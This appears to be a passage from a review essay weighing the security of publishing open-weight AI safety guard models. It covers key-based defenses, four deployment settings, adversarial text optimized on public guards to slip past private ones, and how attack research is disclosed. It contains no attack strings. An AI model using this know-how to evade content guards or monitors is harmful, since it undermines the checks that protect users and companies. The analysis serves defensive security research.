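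Other researchers have tried to build a key into the classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a defense with a public algorithm and a secret key, but does not address an attacker who has access to the key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that watches for unusual activity inside an image classifier. A key determines which internal values the detector checks and how, and the paper proposes changing the key in response to a white-box attack. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classifying it, but replacing the key requires retraining the model.

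*Sitatapatra* (2019) is the closest to what an open guard needs. It builds different keys into copies of an image model so that an attack on one copy does not transfer to another. An attacker who can query a particular copy can still attack it, but has to start again for the next one. According to the paper, a separate key for every unit would be impractical for cheap mass-market products.

A similar scheme for text guards would let a developer publish a guard and each company add its own key. None of these four papers tested such a scheme on a language model, and keys that block transfer between image models may not block it between language models.

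Kerckhoffs's principle supports testing a guard as though attackers had its weights, because the weights may leak and an attacker may be able to approximate them. But it doesn't imply that publishing the weights is harmless. A published cipher remains secure because its key is still secret, and a company that downloads a guard and runs it unchanged has almost nothing secret left.

### Four ways to deploy a guard

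On a personal device, the user usually controls both the generator and the guard. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Llama Guard that Meta compressed to 440 megabytes and that produces its first token in 2.5 seconds or less on an ordinary Android phone. A user who wants harmful content can turn off such a guard, so publishing its weights gives that user almost no new power. Keeping the weights private would also be difficult, because the app has to store them on the phone.

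A local guard can still be useful to people who want it, such as parents who set up a device for a child. It may also screen web pages or messages from strangers. Someone who plants adversarial text in a web page can't turn off the guard on other people's phones, so having its weights would help them write text that gets past it.

The argument against publication is strongest when a company runs an unchanged guard on its own servers. The attacker can't turn the guard off or see its scores, but can use an identical copy to search for text that gets past it. To reproduce the company's verdicts, the attacker also needs a similar policy and the same formatting around the text, which are easiest to match when the company uses the default template. Even if the text gets past the guard, the generator may refuse, or a guard on the response or another of the company's checks may block the attack.

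Even here, the open guard may be better than the alternative. Suppose an open guard that a company has adapted with its own policy misses 5% of ordinary harmful requests and 96% of optimized ones, while a closed endpoint with a fixed policy misses 10% and 40%. If *a* is the share of harmful requests that are optimized, the open guard misses fewer requests overall when

0.05(1 − a) + 0.96a < 0.10(1 − a) + 0.40a

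which is true when *a* is below about 8%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every harmful request as equally serious. People who go to the trouble of optimizing a request may be seeking the most dangerous information, so a company with much to fear from them should give those requests more weight. A small company that can't afford a closed service might otherwise have no guard at all, in which case publication clearly helps.

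If a company fine-tunes a public guard and keeps the new weights private, attackers don't have an exact copy of the guard it uses. Attacks prepared on the public version may still work, as the false alarms on Nvidia's guards suggest. The company can measure this before deployment by optimizing texts against the public guard and running them through its own version. It should also retest accuracy, because fine-tuning on a small set of examples could make the guard miss ordinary harmful content more often.

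If few of the prepared texts work, attackers have to query the company's service, where the company can log and limit their attempts. The company can also train a new derivative after an attack, which takes more work than changing a cipher's key but much less than building a guard from scratch.

Other developers' open guards put a closed endpoint at risk only to the extent that attacks developed against them also work on the endpoint. The risk may be greater when the endpoint's own developer publishes a related model. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a private model that helps screen OpenAI's products. If the two models learned similar shortcuts, attackers could use the public one to develop texts that evade the private one.

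OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the accuracy of these public models with that of the company's internal model, Safety Reasoner, but doesn't compare their errors. On an internal test that required the correct label under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the larger public model 46.3%. On two public datasets, the two models' F1 scores differed by at most two points. Finding out whether the public model helps an attacker would require a transfer test, in which attacks developed against it are tried on Safety Reasoner.

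### What outsiders can test

Publishing a guard's weights also lets independent researchers find its weaknesses. Bassani and Sanchez could run GCG on 13 guards because they had the weights. They did not test closed services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where the same gradient search would have been impossible. Open guards may therefore have a worse reputation than closed ones partly because researchers can test them more thoroughly.

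In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for open safety tools. Their paper reports on a 2024 meeting in San Francisco of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. They argue that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets communities adapt tools to their own languages and needs, and they note that existing content filters focus mainly on English text in chatbots.

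Computing the area under a precision-recall curve requires a probability score for each text, but the paper reports that two closed services, Azure's and GPT-4, did not give developers these scores. Outsiders could therefore measure each service's accuracy only at the setting its operator had chosen. A company running an open guard can also avoid unexpected updates by keeping the same version for as long as it likes.

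Many of the participants had a professional interest in openness. Employees of Meta, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Mozilla helped write the paper, and Mozilla helped fund the work. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the paper does not measure whether open guards are safer than closed ones.

François and colleagues compare open AI tools with open cybersecurity tools. They cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison is weaker for guards because finding a guard's errors does not necessarily lead to a lasting repair, whereas finding a flaw in ordinary software often leads to a patch that removes it. When Kanwat retrained a guard against one kind of attack, new searches still defeated it.

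Open guards are also useful for research that doesn't examine their weights. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict on a text is correct. It treats Granite Guardian 3.1, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard as closed guards, using only their verdicts.

Downloading the weights makes it much easier to repeat a test exactly. Kanwat ran four guards locally and lists their exact versions. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, however, ran through an online service that can pass requests to different hosting companies, and Kanwat did not record the host for some of those tests. Other researchers may therefore be unable to reproduce the exact setup of a test run on someone else's servers, even when the guard's weights are public.

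### Why developers publish guards

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced Llama Guard as part of a collection of open safety tools. Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers, let them customize the guard and encourage companies to work together on safety. It argued that AI developers could not deal with the risks alone. Inan and colleagues also invited researchers to develop and adapt the guard.

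Meta also had a commercial reason, although it did not describe it as one in the announcement. Developers had downloaded its Llama models more than 100 million times, and Meta recommended that they check all inputs and outputs. A free guard made this advice easier to follow and the Llama models easier to use in products.

OpenAI said it released gpt-oss-safeguard to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists. It worked with ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open safety tools. ROOST's chief technology officer said that organizations deserve to study, modify and use critical safety technology freely. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST so that smaller platforms would not each have to build safety tools from scratch.

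OpenAI keeps Safety Reasoner private and doesn't say why in the announcement. It may be concerned about security, but it may also want to protect a valuable product or avoid supporting another public model. The decision therefore isn't clear evidence that OpenAI considers publishing a guard dangerous.

The technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard contains little about attacks on the models' verdicts. OpenAI tested known jailbreaks on the models as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, and calls resistance to jailbreaks "less important" because the recommended uses are internal. That reasoning holds for users who want the guard itself to write something harmful, but an internal guard still reads users' text, so an attacker can try to change its verdict without chatting with it.

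### Publishing attacks on open guards

Bassani and Sanchez, who found a way to fool guard models, published their methods and results but withheld their research materials, citing safety. They say they may share the materials once the research community has substantially addressed the weaknesses.

Withholding the materials makes an attack harder for someone who could copy a finished string but not run a search. It does little to stop a skilled attacker, because the guards and GCG are both public. It also makes the study harder to check. For example, other researchers cannot easily resolve the small discrepancy between the study's table and its text in how many disguised prompts Llama Guard 3 8B missed. The condition for release has no deadline, and nobody has defined how robust guards would have to become to meet it.

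Kanwat did nearly the opposite and published the benchmark, the rules for generating attacks, the defense code and the results, along with an adapter that retrains part of Shieldstral's behavior. The released results contain no new harmful content, because they identify most texts by number and quote only public benchmarks and model outputs that repeat them.

Other researchers can use this material to check the findings and test their own guards, and Shieldstral's users can install the adapter. But the release also gives attackers working tools, and the adapter does not stop someone who searches for new attacks on it. Companies that never install it remain open to the original attack.

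Whether researchers should publish material about attacks on a guard depends on what it adds to what is already public. Results and general methods help companies choose a guard and reveal little that a capable attacker could not find out. A tested string that gets past a widely used guard is more dangerous, because anyone can copy it. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their measurements and sharing the strings only with the guard's developer and others who need to verify the results.
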